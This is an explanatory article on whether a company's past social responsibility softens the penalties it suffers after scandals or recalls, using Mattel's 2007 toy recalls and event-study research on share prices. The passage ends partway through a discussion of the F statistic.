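# Corporate social responsibility as reputational insurance after crises

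## What it means to call good conduct insurance

Reputational insurance is the claim that a company's earlier responsible conduct reduces the penalty it suffers after a negative event, meaning a scandal, accident, recall, lawsuit or regulatory action that harms its standing. The penalty can be a fall in the share price, a fine, a boycott or the loss of good staff. Management and finance researchers have studied the claim since the mid-2000s, mostly as part of research on corporate social responsibility (CSR), which is what a company does for society or its stakeholders beyond what the law requires. Stakeholders are those who affect a company or are affected by it. Those who deal with it directly, such as customers, staff, investors and suppliers, are called primary stakeholders, and others, such as local communities and campaigners, are called secondary.

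In July 2007 the toy maker Mattel had an unusually good reputation for care. Barboza and Story (2007), in *Toymaking in China, Mattel's Way*, reported that independent analysts and even watchdog groups thought it perhaps the best model of how to manufacture prudently in China. Mattel owned the plants that made its most popular toys. In 1997 it had hired S. Prakash Sethi, a professor known for criticizing the mistreatment of workers, to make unannounced visits, and had agreed to let him publish his reports uncensored. In July 2007 a spokeswoman for the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the US regulator, also praised Mattel as a company that lived up to its obligations. Her remark appears in a New York Times report, republished by CorpWatch as *US: Mattel Recalls One Million Toys*, on Mattel's recall at the start of August of 967,000 toys whose paint contained lead. Mattel executives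 said the conclusive data had reached them on the day the newspaper ran its article on the company's precautions.

There is evidence both that Mattel was unlucky and that it was careless. The contractor had worked for it for 15 years and knew its rules. In a further lead-paint recall two weeks later, Mattel blamed a subcontractor that had bought paint from an unauthorised supplier. But Mattel had no process for making sure that its contractors used approved suppliers, the marketing scholar David Hennessey noted in *Chinese toy recalls show need for stringent quality control* (The Christian Science Monitor). The first August recall was also Mattel's 17th in ten years. *Unsafe For Children* (Hoyt, Lee and Tseng, 2008) attributes more than 85 percent of the roughly 20 million toys that Mattel recalled that summer to faulty design, namely magnets that could come loose, rather than to bad paint.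 In Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, the ethicist Thomas Donaldson thought Mattel "already ahead of the pack" in its safety standards, while the law professor Jacques deLisle saw an argument that it had been negligent in not inspecting its suppliers more closely.

Minor and Morgan (2011), in *CSR as Reputation Insurance*, use Mattel to introduce their theory. They picture a scale from "bad luck" to "bad management". Investors and regulators have to place an accident on this scale, usually before they know much about it, so they rely partly on what they already believe about the company. If its past good conduct leads them to place the accident closer to bad luck, the company loses less.

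### Premium, loss and payout

With fire insurance, a building's owner pays a premium every year, and the insurer pays out if the building burns. *The Relationship between Corporate Philanthropy and Shareholder Wealth* (Godfrey, 2005) worked out the equivalent for good deeds, and later studies have largely built on that version. The premium is what the company spends on CSR. It must keep spending, because a company that gives only once gets no cover, as Godfrey remarks in BYU Marriott School of Management's *Corporate philanthropy adds to shareholder wealth, says BYU study*. The insured property is the company's "relational wealth", the part of its value that rests on other people's attitudes: the commitment of staff, the trust of suppliers, the brand in customers' minds, and its legitimacy with communities and regulators. The payout comes as avoided losses rather than money, for example when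 a fine is lower or a boycott ends sooner.

What counts as a premium depends on the definition of CSR. Shiu and Yang (2016), in *Does Engagement in Corporate Social Responsibility Provide Strategic Insurance-Like Effects?*, contrast definitions that cover only voluntary acts with an older, wider one that also includes a company's economic and legal responsibilities. On the narrow definition, which Godfrey adopts, letting Sethi publish uncensored reports was CSR, but keeping lead out of toy paint was not, because US law had banned it since 1978. Godfrey draws the line there because obeying the rules makes a company look responsible, whereas doing more than anyone can demand may make it look exemplary.

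Godfrey also borrows from the economics of insurance to ask how large a premium makes sense. Let *A* be the company's safe assets, *L* the relational wealth at risk, and *q* the chance in a given year of a bad act that wipes *L* out. Without cover, the company's expected wealth is

*q* × *A* + (1 − *q*) × (*A* + *L*) = *A* + *L* − *qL*.

With full cover at a premium *p*, the company has *A* + *L* − *p* for certain. This equals its expected value without cover when *p* = *qL*. A company with a 3 percent yearly chance of losing $200 million of goodwill could therefore spend up to $6 million a year on protecting it, or $3 million if good deeds would save only half the loss. Godfrey calls this the optimal level, but it is better read as a break-even price for a company that is indifferent to risk. Nobody can measure *q* or *L* precisely, so the formula is little more than a guide to thinking.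 It also has the uncomfortable implication that the company most likely to do harm has the most reason to buy goodwill, because the premium worth paying rises with *q*. A fire insurer would charge such a customer more or inspect the property before offering cover.

When good conduct serves as insurance, there is no insurer and no contract. Godfrey finds that relational wealth fails three of the six textbook conditions for a working insurance market. It differs too much from one company to the next for an insurer to pool the risks. Many of the events that damage it, such as closing a plant, are deliberate, whereas insurance is meant for accidents. The loss is also very hard to measure, because damage to a brand can spread over many markets and last for years.

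If good conduct is insurance, the public is the insurer, though it never agreed to be. The premium is what a company spends on good conduct, and the payout is leniency after a crisis. The people who benefit from the premium are often not the ones who decide on the payout. A donation to a school benefits the school, but the leniency has to come from shareholders, shoppers and officials who received none of the money and owe the company nothing. Shiu and Yang found that the protection disappeared after a second negative event, whereas someone with an ordinary policy can usually claim again.

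The comparison with insurance is weakest on motive. A fire insurer does not care why the owner bought the policy, but in Godfrey's account stakeholders care why a company does good. The company is protected by moral capital, the goodwill they grant when they believe that good deeds reflect good motives. If they conclude that the company was only trying to win favour, he argues, its standing falls below where it would have been without the good deeds.

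CSR also covers different risks from real insurance, since goodwill helps only when people could blame the company. Insurers routinely cover floods and earthquakes, but Minor and Morgan point out that CSR doesn't help with them because nobody blames the company for a flood.

### Why ordinary years can hide the benefit

Scholars have studied for decades whether responsible companies make more money, with mixed results. Zhao and Murrell (2016), summarised in HEC Paris' *Does CSR protect shareholder value?*, repeated a well-known earlier study and found that good financial results predicted later social performance, but not the reverse. This seems to weaken the case for CSR to shareholders.

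Minor and Morgan compare studying the average returns to good conduct with judging earthquake insurance in San Francisco by ten years of premiums and claims. If no large earthquake struck in that time, the insurance would look like a terrible investment. It would have been one over those ten years, but the period was too short to include the event the policy covers. Product recalls are also rare. Minor and Morgan counted about 15 a year among the companies of the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, between 1991 and 2006, which gives each company roughly a 3 percent chance in any year. A study of average returns therefore consists almost entirely of years in which a company spends money on good conduct and has no crisis in which to benefit from it. For this reason, Minor and Morgan look at companies just after something has gone wrong.

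This is a good reason not to treat the older results as a refutation, but it is not evidence that the insurance works, because a worthless policy would produce the same ten years of data. The firm also still has to pay the premiums, so a benefit that arrives in three years out of a hundred has to be large enough to cover the other ninety-seven.

### Fewer events, smaller losses, faster recovery

Saying that CSR "protects" a company can mean that it makes negative events rarer, reduces the loss when one occurs, or shortens the recovery. Only the last two count as insurance here. Making events rarer is prevention, which risk economists call self-protection to distinguish it from self-insurance. Unlike rewiring an old house, insuring it does not make a fire less likely.

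Minor and Morgan give an example of each kind of benefit, prevention and leniency. An energy company that invests in managing environmental risk will probably have fewer environmental accidents. A company that invests in its local community may have just as many, but its neighbours may be more inclined to give it the benefit of the doubt than to call a lawyer. Some spending can bring both benefits. After its recalls, Mattel promised to test every batch of paint for lead, which would keep lead off toys and might also reassure parents. A gift to a children's hospital could only reassure them. The two kinds of benefit may be worth the same to shareholders, but they are very different for everyone else, because prevention spares people the harm, while leniency only changes how much the company pays for it.

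Faster recovery has the least support in this early work. Godfrey predicts in the BYU release that the share price of a generous company "will rebound more quickly", but his article is theoretical and contains no data on recoveries.

A smaller loss after a crisis also doesn't necessarily mean that people judged the company leniently. Mattel kept more than two-thirds of the 967,000 toys from reaching consumers by alerting retailers before it announced the first August recall. That made the accident smaller, and probably cheaper for Mattel, whether or not anyone was lenient. To detect leniency, researchers have to compare companies after similarly serious events.

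### Who can be lenient

After a crisis, investors can hold their shares. Minor and Morgan stress that a share price after an accident partly reflects investors' guesses about future accidents, so those who blame bad luck for the first one have less reason to lower their valuation of the company. Customers can keep buying, although this is weak evidence of forgiveness when they have little choice. As the marketing professor Lisa Bolton told Knowledge at Wharton, a child who wants an Elmo toy wants that particular character, and Mattel had the licences for many such characters. Staff can stay and keep working willingly, and suppliers can keep trusting the company.

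Regulators have limited resources and must choose their cases. Minor and Morgan expect them to pursue a company less fiercely, or not at all, if they think it was probably unlucky. DeLisle noted, however, that under US law Mattel would be strictly liable for defects in its products, even if it had been careful, so a good record would not get it out of paying. A good record might still affect the amount. DeLisle cited studies in which injured people settled for less after an apology, but an apology comes after the event, and reputational insurance concerns conduct before it.

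These groups need not agree. The regulator that had praised Mattel later fined it. CPSC's *Mattel, Fisher-Price to Pay $2.3 Million Civil Penalty* (2009) describes the penalty as the highest up to then for importing or distributing a regulated product in violation of the rules. CPSC staff alleged that Mattel and its subsidiary had knowingly broken the lead-paint ban, which both denied. The case involved about 95 toy models and up to two million toys, and nobody can say what a company with a poor reputation would have paid for the same offence. The fine therefore doesn't show that Mattel's good reputation was worth nothing. A single case always lacks this comparison, which is why most researchers have turned to large samples and share prices.

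### Measuring the penalty

Mattel's shares fell 1.7 percent on the day it apologised for the first August recall, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Mattel apologizes for recall of toys* (2007). We need to compare that fall with the rest of the market to judge how much the recall cost investors. It may have cost them nothing if most shares fell by as much, but more than 1.7 percent if most rose.

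An event study deals with this problem by measuring how far a share price departs from its expected path around a piece of news. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the standard procedure. The researcher first takes a stretch of ordinary trading, for instance the 120 days before the event, and estimates how the share usually moves with the market:

expected return = *a* + *b* × market return.

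The researcher then subtracts the expected return on the day of the news from the actual return to get the abnormal return, the part that general market movements do not explain. Suppose a company has an *a* of zero and a *b* of 1.25, and the market falls 0.8 percent on the day of a recall. The company's shares would then be expected to fall 1 percent. If they fall 4 percent, the abnormal return is −4 − (−1) = −3 percent, which is a loss of $600 million for a company worth $20 billion. News can leak early or take time to affect the price, so researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days to get a cumulative abnormal return. Minor and Morgan use two days, the day of the announcement and the day before. Shiu and Yang use a window from three days before the event to three days after.

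The method assumes that investors take in news quickly and price it sensibly. Of the effects described above, it can show only a smaller loss. The window of a few days closes long before anyone could observe a faster recovery, and because every company in the sample has had a negative event, the method cannot show whether good conduct makes such events rarer. It records the judgement of investors, who may be guessing at what customers and regulators will do. As Minor and Morgan concede, the fall in share price also includes the cost of the recall as well as any damage to reputation.

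A researcher also needs a measure of how responsible the company was before the crisis. Most of the studies use a CSR rating, a score for responsible conduct that a specialist firm sells, and many use the ratings of one firm, KLD. It scores companies on their treatment of communities, employees and the environment, and on governance, diversity, human rights and products. KLD scores strengths and concerns separately, so a company can rate well for its charity and badly for its product safety in the same year. The scores are coarse, but a researcher can use them to test the claim. If the company in the example had a poor rating and lost 3 percent, a highly rated company should lose less after a comparable recall.

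## Why a good record might soften blame, or sharpen it

Godfrey argues that good deeds create moral capital when people judge them sincere. In his account, moral capital leads people to see a company's later bad act as less intentional, so they punish it less. Lighter punishment preserves the assets that rest on relationships, such as customers' trust, which leaves shareholders better off. He developed the argument for corporate giving but expected it to hold for any good work that the law does not require.

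### Testing Godfrey's argument

A gift creates moral capital only if people approve of both the cause and the motive. Godfrey's example is the telephone company AT&T, a long-time donor to Planned Parenthood, the US reproductive-health organisation. In 1990 AT&T ended its support under pressure from anti-abortion groups. Supporters of abortion rights could conclude that it had never believed in the cause, while opponents had little reason to give the company credit for a decision they had forced.

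The requirement of sincerity is the weakest part of the argument. Godfrey assumes that managers want to maximise shareholders' wealth, and he advises them to give because giving protects it. A manager who follows this advice has a motive that would undo this protection if people noticed it. Godfrey is aware of the danger, and recommends that companies give to causes that fit their identity, keep their giving steady, respond to changing needs, and publish what they give and why. A company that gives in order to be insured cannot easily follow the last recommendation, because it would have to either lie about its motive or reveal it and lose the protection.

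Moral capital depends on what people believe about a company's motives, so an insincere company that nobody sees through is as well insured as a sincere one. But during a scandal, journalists and lawyers start reading a company's internal emails, so an insincere company is likely to lose this protection when it needs it. Many companies presumably give for mixed reasons. Godfrey says little about them because he treats a gift as either genuine or an attempt to win favour.

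Godfrey takes the link between moral capital and lighter punishment from criminal law. A common-law offence usually requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a harmful act. Intention, knowledge of the harm, recklessness or negligence can each count as a guilty mind. A company's good deeds would then work like character evidence in a trial. Godfrey assumes, without testing it, that customers, staff and neighbours reason as a court does.

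Godfrey's comparison with the US Sentencing Guidelines gives charity only modest support. Under the guidelines, courts score how culpable a company is. Godfrey lists four factors that affect the score: whether the company repaired the harm, whether it had a serious compliance programme, whether it reported the offence and cooperated, and its history of offences and moral behaviour. Gifts to schools or orchestras could count only as part of that history. Charity is also better evidence against deliberate harm than against negligence. A generous company may be less likely to poison a river on purpose, but its generosity is little evidence that it maintained its equipment.

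Moral capital protects a company's relationships only if the people who approve of its gifts are also the people it depends on. Godfrey contrasts Thule, a Swedish maker of bicycle and ski racks, with AT&T. Many of Thule's customers care about protecting the wilderness, so a gift to that cause would appeal to them. AT&T's customers had little in common, and a gift that pleased some could offend others. He advises companies like AT&T to support causes that almost everyone approves of, such as clean water or literacy.

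Shareholders gain only if the protection is worth more than it costs. Godfrey sets aside the possibility that executives give for their own prestige. His formula for the premium also implies that the riskiest companies have the most reason to be generous. If the public knew this, it would have grounds to treat generosity as a warning, which undermines his starting point.

### Bad luck or bad management

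In Minor and Morgan's account, a good record helps because it is evidence of competence and care, which makes an accident look more like bad luck than bad management. A company could benefit even if people believed it was careful only out of self-interest.

Minor and Morgan put more weight on avoiding harm than on doing good. A bad manager can easily copy a good one's donations and publicise them. To copy a good manager's purchasing, he would have to investigate how suppliers treat their workers, find alternatives where necessary, and keep checking, which would largely make him a good manager. Such care is hard to see, however. The accounts do not list the extra cost of using a better supplier separately, and Minor and Morgan stress that conduct will not affect investors' and regulators' judgement if they cannot observe it.

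Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, makes it possible to work out how much a good record should help. The numbers here are an illustration and do not come from any study. Suppose that careful firms have an incident in 1 percent of years and careless firms in 5 percent. If *c* is the probability that observers gave to the firm being careful before an incident, then afterwards

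probability that the firm is careless = 5(1 − *c*) / [5(1 − *c*) + *c*].

| Belief that the firm is careful, before any incident | Belief that it is careless, after one incident | Belief that it is careless, after two incidents |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 96% |
| 80% | 56% | 86% |
| 95% | 21% | 57% |

After one incident, observers are fairly sure the firm that started at 50 percent is careless, but they are nearly undecided about the firm that started at 80 percent. A second incident shrinks the gap between the two from 28 percentage points to 10, which removes most of the protection. This fits Shiu and Yang's finding that protection disappeared after a second event.

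A clean record alone builds such a reputation slowly, because careless firms also have no incident in 95 percent of years. Observers who started out 50 percent sure that a firm was careful would need to see about 34 years in a row without an incident to become 80 percent sure. A single incident would then lower their confidence to below 50 percent.

Good conduct can change beliefs much faster if careful firms are more likely to engage in it. Suppose that 80 percent of careful firms, but only 20 percent of careless ones, let an outsider inspect their factories unannounced and publish the results, much as Mattel did with Sethi. Careless firms hold back because they fear what the inspector would find. Observers who saw a 50 percent chance that a firm was careful should raise it to 80 percent as soon as they learn that the firm has agreed to inspections.

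Donations don't help observers tell careful firms from careless ones if careless firms can donate just as cheaply and want the goodwill just as much. Both kinds of firm will then donate equally often, say 60 percent of each. Observers who see a donation should still put the chance that the firm is careless at 50 percent, and after an incident they will put it at 83 percent, as they would if the firm had given nothing. A larger donation makes no difference if careless firms can match it.

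Giving could even count against a firm if careless firms are more eager to gain goodwill. If 60 percent of careless firms donate but only 30 percent of careful firms do, a donation should raise observers' belief that a firm is careless from 50 percent to 67 percent. If careless firms are also about five times as likely to have an incident, one incident would then raise that belief to 91 percent. Minor and Morgan found that companies known for both good deeds and bad behaviour lost the most value after recalls. They suggest something similar when they describe good deeds as a "fig leaf" for bad behaviour.

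Less blame does not always mean a smaller fall in the share price. In the illustration, the same incident lowers confidence in one firm from 80 to 44 percent, a fall of 36 points, and in the other from 50 to 17 percent, a fall of 33. If a fine depends on how careless people now think a firm is, the better-regarded firm should pay less. But if investors had already paid extra for its good name, its shares could fall just as far. Only a very strong reputation clearly reduces the fall as well. When confidence starts at 95 percent, it drops by only 16 points.

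Minor (2015), in *The Value of Corporate Citizenship*, combined this account with Godfrey's in a single model. A company's loss after an event is

loss = *K* × *r* / (1 + *M*),

where *K* is the loss if everyone is certain that the company was at fault, *r* is the probability they give to that, and *M* is the moral capital it has from charity. Take a *K* of $300 million. With an *r* of 83 percent and no moral capital, the company loses about $250 million. A record of care that lowers *r* to 56 percent would cut the loss to about $167 million, and so would an *M* of 0.5.

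The two forms of protection are worth the same to this company after an event, but they have different effects on how often events happen. In Minor's model, companies that invest in responsible operations work harder to prevent accidents and have fewer of them. Companies that build up moral capital through charity have more accidents, because each one costs them less, so their managers have less reason to prevent it. Minor also allows for insincere donors, who copy the sincere ones and can reduce the protection or turn it into an extra cost.

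### Moral credits and moral credentials

Psychologists make a similar distinction. *Moral Self-Licensing* (Merritt, Effron and Monin, 2010) reviews research on how good deeds free people to behave worse, and on when others excuse that behavior. Good deeds can work as moral credits, which offset bad deeds the way deposits offset withdrawals, or as moral credentials, which change how people interpret an ambiguous act.

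Suppose a manager with a long record of hiring people from minorities dismisses a Black employee, and it is unclear whether the reason was racism or poor work. The record serves as a credential if it leads onlookers to conclude that the reason must have been poor work. It serves as a credit if they think the reason was racism but feel that the manager has earned some leniency.

Godfrey's moral capital combines credentials and credits. He describes credentials when he compares it to character evidence, but he also calls it a reservoir that a company can draw on, which suggests credits. Merritt and colleagues propose two ways to tell them apart. Only credentials should make the act itself look less bad. Credits should run out, while credentials could cover any number of acts, as long as each has a plausible innocent explanation.

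The Bayesian illustration suggests that credentials can run out. Each ambiguous incident is some evidence of carelessness, so people should become less willing to accept an innocent explanation after each one. Either mechanism could therefore explain protection that fades after a second event.

The evidence is also hard to interpret because many studies had no baseline group to show whether good deeds had licensed anything, according to the review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*. Merritt and colleagues describe the same difficulty in a study of onlookers. Israeli seventh graders were readier to excuse wrongdoing by well-behaved children than by badly behaved ones, but not significantly readier than by children with a mixed record. Comparisons of highly rated companies with poorly rated ones have this problem too, because the difference may be a penalty for a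 bad record rather than a reward for a good one.

### How a good record can raise expectations

The main rival to these accounts is expectancy violations theory, from communication research. Lin-Hi and Blumberg (2016), in *The Link Between (Not) Practicing CSR and Corporate Reputation*, apply it to companies. According to the theory, people pay more attention to someone whose behaviour departs noticeably from what they expect, and they react more strongly when the departure is larger. Good deeds raise expectations of a company, so its misconduct departs further from them than the same misconduct by an ordinary company would. Lin-Hi and Blumberg accept that a good record can also soften blame, partly because people tend to discount news that contradicts what they already believe.

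Prominence may add to the effect. In *Reputation as a Benefit and a Burden*, Zavyalova, Pfarrer and colleagues (2016) argue that wrongdoing at a highly regarded organisation stands out more than similar wrongdoing elsewhere. In an example from Godfrey's article that fits this argument, California regulators pursued Sears Auto Centers for consumer fraud in the early 1990s but left most of its more than 11,000 small competitors alone.

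A firm can fall further than another without ending up lower. In the Bayesian illustration, the firm that started at 80 percent loses slightly more confidence than the firm that started at 50, but people still suspect it less. A good record is a disadvantage overall only if disappointment adds so much to the punishment that the admired company ends up worse off than an ordinary one would. In *The Liability of Good Reputation*, Rhee and Haunschild (2006) found that a good reputation could be a liability for carmakers after recalls. They measured lost market share, which is evidence of a larger fall but not necessarily of a lower final standing.

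People may also impose a hypocrisy penalty, which is extra blame for a company whose conduct contradicts what it claimed about itself. *Moral Cleansing as Hypocrisy* sets out two theories of what people find hypocritical. The first is that hypocrites send false signals, as a company would if it advertised its safety while hiding a defect. The second is that hypocrites enjoy undeserved moral benefits, such as feeling less guilty than they should, even if they have misled nobody. If the second theory applies to companies, one that responds to an accident by pointing to its charity risks the penalty, because it is openly asking for such a benefit.

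Lin-Hi and Blumberg propose that whether a good record softens or sharpens blame depends on the company's efforts to avoid harm. If the company took care, its good deeds look consistent with the rest of its conduct, and people are more willing to blame circumstances. Otherwise, the deeds look like a cover for bad conduct. This is plausible but hard to apply during a scandal, when people usually disagree about whether the company took care. Researchers can test it only if someone measured the company's care beforehand.

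Zavyalova and colleagues think the outcome depends on who is judging. They expect people who see an organisation as part of their identity to be guided mainly by goodwill, and everyone else by disappointment. They studied donations to US universities that had broken college sports rules. As violations mounted, highly regarded universities received more from their alumni than other universities did, and less from other donors. However, donations from their alumni also declined as violations increased.

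### When to expect softer or harsher blame

A good record should help most when it is unclear who was at fault. Godfrey cites the oil company Unocal, which critics accused of supporting repression around a gas pipeline in Burma. Unocal denied it and pointed to its spending on schools and health care in the region. Godfrey expects such evidence to count most when other signs of a company's character are mixed, as he thought Unocal's were. When the wrongdoing is plain, as at Enron, he expects charity to be useless or to look hypocritical, as the rival theory does. But doubt about fault does not guarantee leniency. Zavyalova and colleagues chose cases in which responsibility was unclear, and the well-regarded universities still did worse with donors who were not alumni.

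The effect of a good record also depends on whether the good deeds and the bad act are in the same domain. Godfrey expects gifts unrelated to the accident to protect a company, whereas in Minor and Morgan's account the record has to be evidence about the accident. *Letting people off the hook* (Effron and Monin, 2010) found in experiments that good deeds in the same domain or a different one excused ambiguous behaviour, but only those in a different domain excused blatant wrongdoing. A sexual harasser got some leniency for having campaigned against teenage drug use, but not for having campaigned against sexual harassment.

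This suggests that a strong safety record would help a company after an unexplained accident, but could make matters worse if managers turned out to have ignored warnings. Since the facts often emerge over months, the same record could reduce blame in the first week and increase it later.

Repeated scandals should weaken both effects. Each one uses up credits and makes innocent explanations less believable. Each also lowers expectations, so a third scandal should disappoint people less than the first. After several scandals, a company's past charity should make little difference to how people treat it.

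The cost of a good deed is evidence of care mainly when a careless firm would have to pay more for it than a careful one. Accepting unannounced inspections is good evidence because they would cost a careless firm much more. But inspections also raise expectations, so a company that accepts them has more to lose if it is later caught cheating. A cheap, heavily advertised donation may be the worst choice, because it is no evidence of care but can still lead people to expect better of the company.

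## Share prices after company scandals

Bad news about a company's conduct usually lowers its share price, though by less than famous scandals might suggest. Krüger (2015), in *Corporate Goodness and Shareholder Wealth*, collected 1,542 pieces of negative news from 2001 to 2007 about how US companies treated communities, customers, staff or the environment. Over the eleven trading days around the news, abnormal returns averaged −0.88 percent overall, −2.14 percent for news about communities and −1.54 percent for news about the environment.

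Investors seem to have become less forgiving of companies that harm the environment. In *Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Reaction* (2013), Flammer studied 156 Wall Street Journal reports of such harm from 1980 to 2009. The average abnormal return over two days was −0.65 percent. In the 1980s it was −0.42 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, but by the 2000s it had reached −1.12 percent. She argues that once care for the environment became the norm, investors punished companies more for falling short of it.

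These falls include the expected cost of fines and clean-ups as well as any damage to reputation. Nicolas, Desroziers and colleagues (2023), in *ESG Reputation Risk Matters*, tried to isolate the reputational damage. They looked for bursts of negative tweets about the environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct of 100 large US companies, and dropped any burst within five days of an earnings release or news of a controversy. The remaining 665 bursts, from 2016 to 2022, came with an average share price fall of 0.29 percent over two days. The figure is approximate because they scaled each return by its usual variability.

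In Minor and Morgan's sample of 184 product recalls, the average abnormal return was −0.8 percent, with a standard deviation of 5.9 percentage points. An average fall this small leaves little loss for a good record to prevent, and returns vary so much that a small benefit is hard to detect. If a good record reduced the average fall by half a percentage point, a researcher would need about 2,200 recalls by well-regarded companies and as many by others to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference in a simple comparison.

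The standard error of an estimate shows roughly how far chance alone could move it. Researchers usually call an effect statistically significant if it is at least twice its standard error. If there were no real effect, chance would produce a result that large about one time in twenty. Several of the studies below also count effects of about 1.6 standard errors as significant, a threshold that chance would reach about one time in ten.

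### Which good deeds help

Godfrey, Merrill and Hansen (2009), in *The Relationship Between Corporate Social Responsibility and Shareholder Value*, tested Godfrey's theory of moral capital on 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They found that CSR aimed at society or at secondary stakeholders, such as local communities, reduced the loss to shareholders, while CSR aimed at a company's trading partners did not.

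This result fits the theory well. Generosity to customers or suppliers is weak evidence of good motives, because the company benefits from it in ordinary business. A gift to people who buy nothing from the company is better evidence. The result fits less well with Minor and Morgan's account, in which a good record helps because it is evidence of competence and care. If so, a company's care for its customers should help it most when a product fails. But the legal actions also included patent disputes and bribery cases, and careful treatment of customers is little evidence of how a company behaved in those.

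For each area of conduct, Krüger tested whether a company lost less after bad news if KLD had already credited it with a strength in that area. After bad news about community relations, companies without such a strength lost 4.9 percent over 21 trading days, while companies with one lost 1.1 percent. The difference of 3.8 points is large, but it is based on 83 events and is significant only by the looser standard.

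In the other five areas (diversity, employee relations, the environment, human rights and products), a good record made no detectable difference. Nearly half of the bad news concerned products. Companies with a product strength lost about one point more after such news than companies without one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. This fits poorly with the view that investors use a company's record of care to judge an accident.

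Krüger also checked whether strengths in one area helped after bad news in another. Of the 36 combinations of six kinds of strength and six kinds of news, three were significant by the looser standard, and chance alone would be expected to produce three or four. One of the three supports Godfrey and colleagues, since companies with good community relations lost 2.2 points less after bad news about their products. But in another, companies with a human rights strength lost 15.8 points more after bad news about communities, which is hard to believe. Accepting the first result but not the second would require a reason to treat them differently.

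Flammer found that a good environmental record gave companies some protection. After a report of environmental harm, a company's shares fell about 0.26 points less for each environmental strength KLD had listed the previous year, and about 0.29 points more for each environmental concern. The evidence for the protection is somewhat weaker than the evidence for the penalty, and is significant only by the looser standard. KLD's ratings were available for only 47 of her 156 events, and she used eight variables to explain the returns on those 47.

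Krüger's finding on the environment is compatible with Flammer's. He estimates the protection at 0.9 points, with a standard error of about 2.3 points, which is too imprecise to detect an effect as small as hers.

### Good deeds at companies with a bad record

Minor and Morgan sorted recalls by S&P 500 companies from 1991 to 2006 into four groups, based on whether KLD had credited the company with good deeds, flagged it for harm, done both or done neither. The returns cover two days. The standard errors in the last column are calculated from the published standard deviations.

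| Company's record before the recall | Recalls | Average abnormal return | Standard deviation (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Good deeds only | 19 | +1.10% | 2.97 | 0.68 |
| Neither | 55 | −0.50% | 4.63 | 0.62 |
| Harm only | 83 | −0.90% | 5.86 | 0.64 |
| Harm and good deeds | 27 | −2.51% | 8.97 | 1.73 |

They conclude that good deeds protect a company that avoids harm and count against one that doesn't. The second half of that conclusion has weak support. Harmful companies that also did good lost 1.61 points more than companies that only did harm, but the standard error of this gap is

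√(5.86² / 83 + 8.97² / 27) ≈ 1.84 points.

Chance often produces gaps smaller than their standard error. This also applies to the claim that avoiding harm halves the loss, from 0.9 to 0.5 percent, because that gap of 0.4 points has a standard error of 0.9.

The best-supported difference, 2.0 percentage points, is between companies with only good deeds and companies with only harm. It is slightly more than twice its standard error, but it is based on 19 recalls and is one of six possible comparisons among the four groups. It also does not separate the effect of doing good from the effect of avoiding harm. If we ignore harm, companies with good deeds did slightly worse than those without, losing an average of 1.0 percent compared with 0.7 percent.

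The large standard deviation in the last group suggests that a few very bad recalls pulled its average down. Some of them may be recalls by Boston Scientific, which makes stents, the small tubes that hold arteries open. Minor and Morgan use the company and its competitor Guidant as a case study. KLD rated the two companies' good deeds similarly for most of the period but usually gave Boston Scientific the worse score for harm. Boston Scientific's shares fell 18.9 percent after a recall in 2004 and 12.1 percent after one in 2006. If both recalls are in the group of 27, they account for about 1.1 points of its average loss of 2.5.

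Minor and Morgan use Guidant and Boston Scientific to illustrate their theory. Guidant's shares rose 3.1 percent after a recall in 2003 and fell only 4.9 percent after one in 2006. Earlier recalls fit the theory less well. Boston Scientific's shares gained 5.5 percent after a recall in 1998, which Minor and Morgan take as a sign that investors thought the company vigilant. Guidant had a similar record when it recalled a stent in 2001, but its shares fell 6.5 percent. Minor and Morgan suggest that investors had lost patience with recalls by then. That may be right, but if similar records can lead to either a gain or a loss, the case does little to test the theory, and Minor and Morgan themselves call it only suggestive.

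Investors do not seem to dismiss a harmful company's good deeds as a cover for its misconduct when they first hear of them. Krüger also studied 574 pieces of good news about companies' conduct. On average, share prices fell by about half a percent over 21 days, perhaps because investors thought the money was wasted. But when the good news concerned the environment, share prices fell 2.5 percent at companies with no known environmental problems and rose 1.1 percent at companies that KLD had flagged for such problems. He found the same pattern for employee relations and human rights.

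Krüger calls spending that fixes a known problem "offsetting CSR". He argues that investors approve of it, but suspect managers of buying themselves a good name when there is nothing to fix. For investors to approve, the improvement generally had to be in the area where the company had the problem. They seem to be rewarding prevention more than goodwill, since a company that cleans up a dirty plant can expect fewer fines and accidents.

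Even so, investors may welcome such repairs and then react badly if the company causes harm again. Krüger found that companies with high credit ratings lost more after bad news than companies with low ones, which suggests that disappointment matters. He thinks the news changed investors' minds most when it contradicted their beliefs. But a credit rating measures financial strength, and investors may react differently when a company's morals disappoint them.

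### Long records and repeated scandals

If people doubt a company's motives, a long record of good conduct should convince them more than a recent one. Shiu and Yang tested this on a much larger sample. They searched the Wall Street Journal for 18 keywords such as "fraud", "pollution" and "lawsuits", and kept 1,384 negative events at 399 companies between 2000 and 2008. They compared each company's KLD score with the average for its industry. They used the current year's score to measure short-term CSR. To measure long-term CSR, they combined the previous three years' scores, giving the most weight to the latest.

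Over the study's seven-day window, long-term CSR significantly reduced the fall in the share price, but short-term CSR did not. The study's units are not entirely clear, but on the most plausible reading, a company that had scored twice its industry's average for three years lost about 0.8 points less than an average company. The study found no significant effect on bond prices across the whole sample. Bondholders have less to fear from a scandal because a company has to pay them before its shareholders.

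The results for the day of the event alone do not support the distinction between long and short CSR records. Shiu and Yang report long-term CSR as significant and short-term CSR as insignificant, but the short-term estimate is about 1.7 times its standard error and the long-term estimate only 1.4 times. Any test that counts the long-term estimate as significant should also count the short-term one. The claim that only a long record helps therefore depends on the seven-day results.

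Even a long CSR record explains little about what happens to any one company. The paper's model, which includes company size and the ratio of market value to book value as well as the two CSR measures, explains about 4 percent of the variation in returns (*R*²) on the day of the event and 3 percent over seven days. Share prices move for many reasons, so a low *R*² is not a flaw, but a manager could not count on a good rating to protect the share price in a particular crisis.

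There is also an error somewhere in the published figures. The *F* statistic tests whether the variables in a model jointly explain more than chance would. For *n* events and *k* variables,

*F* = (*R*² / *k*) / [(1 − *R*²) / (*n* − *k* − 1)].

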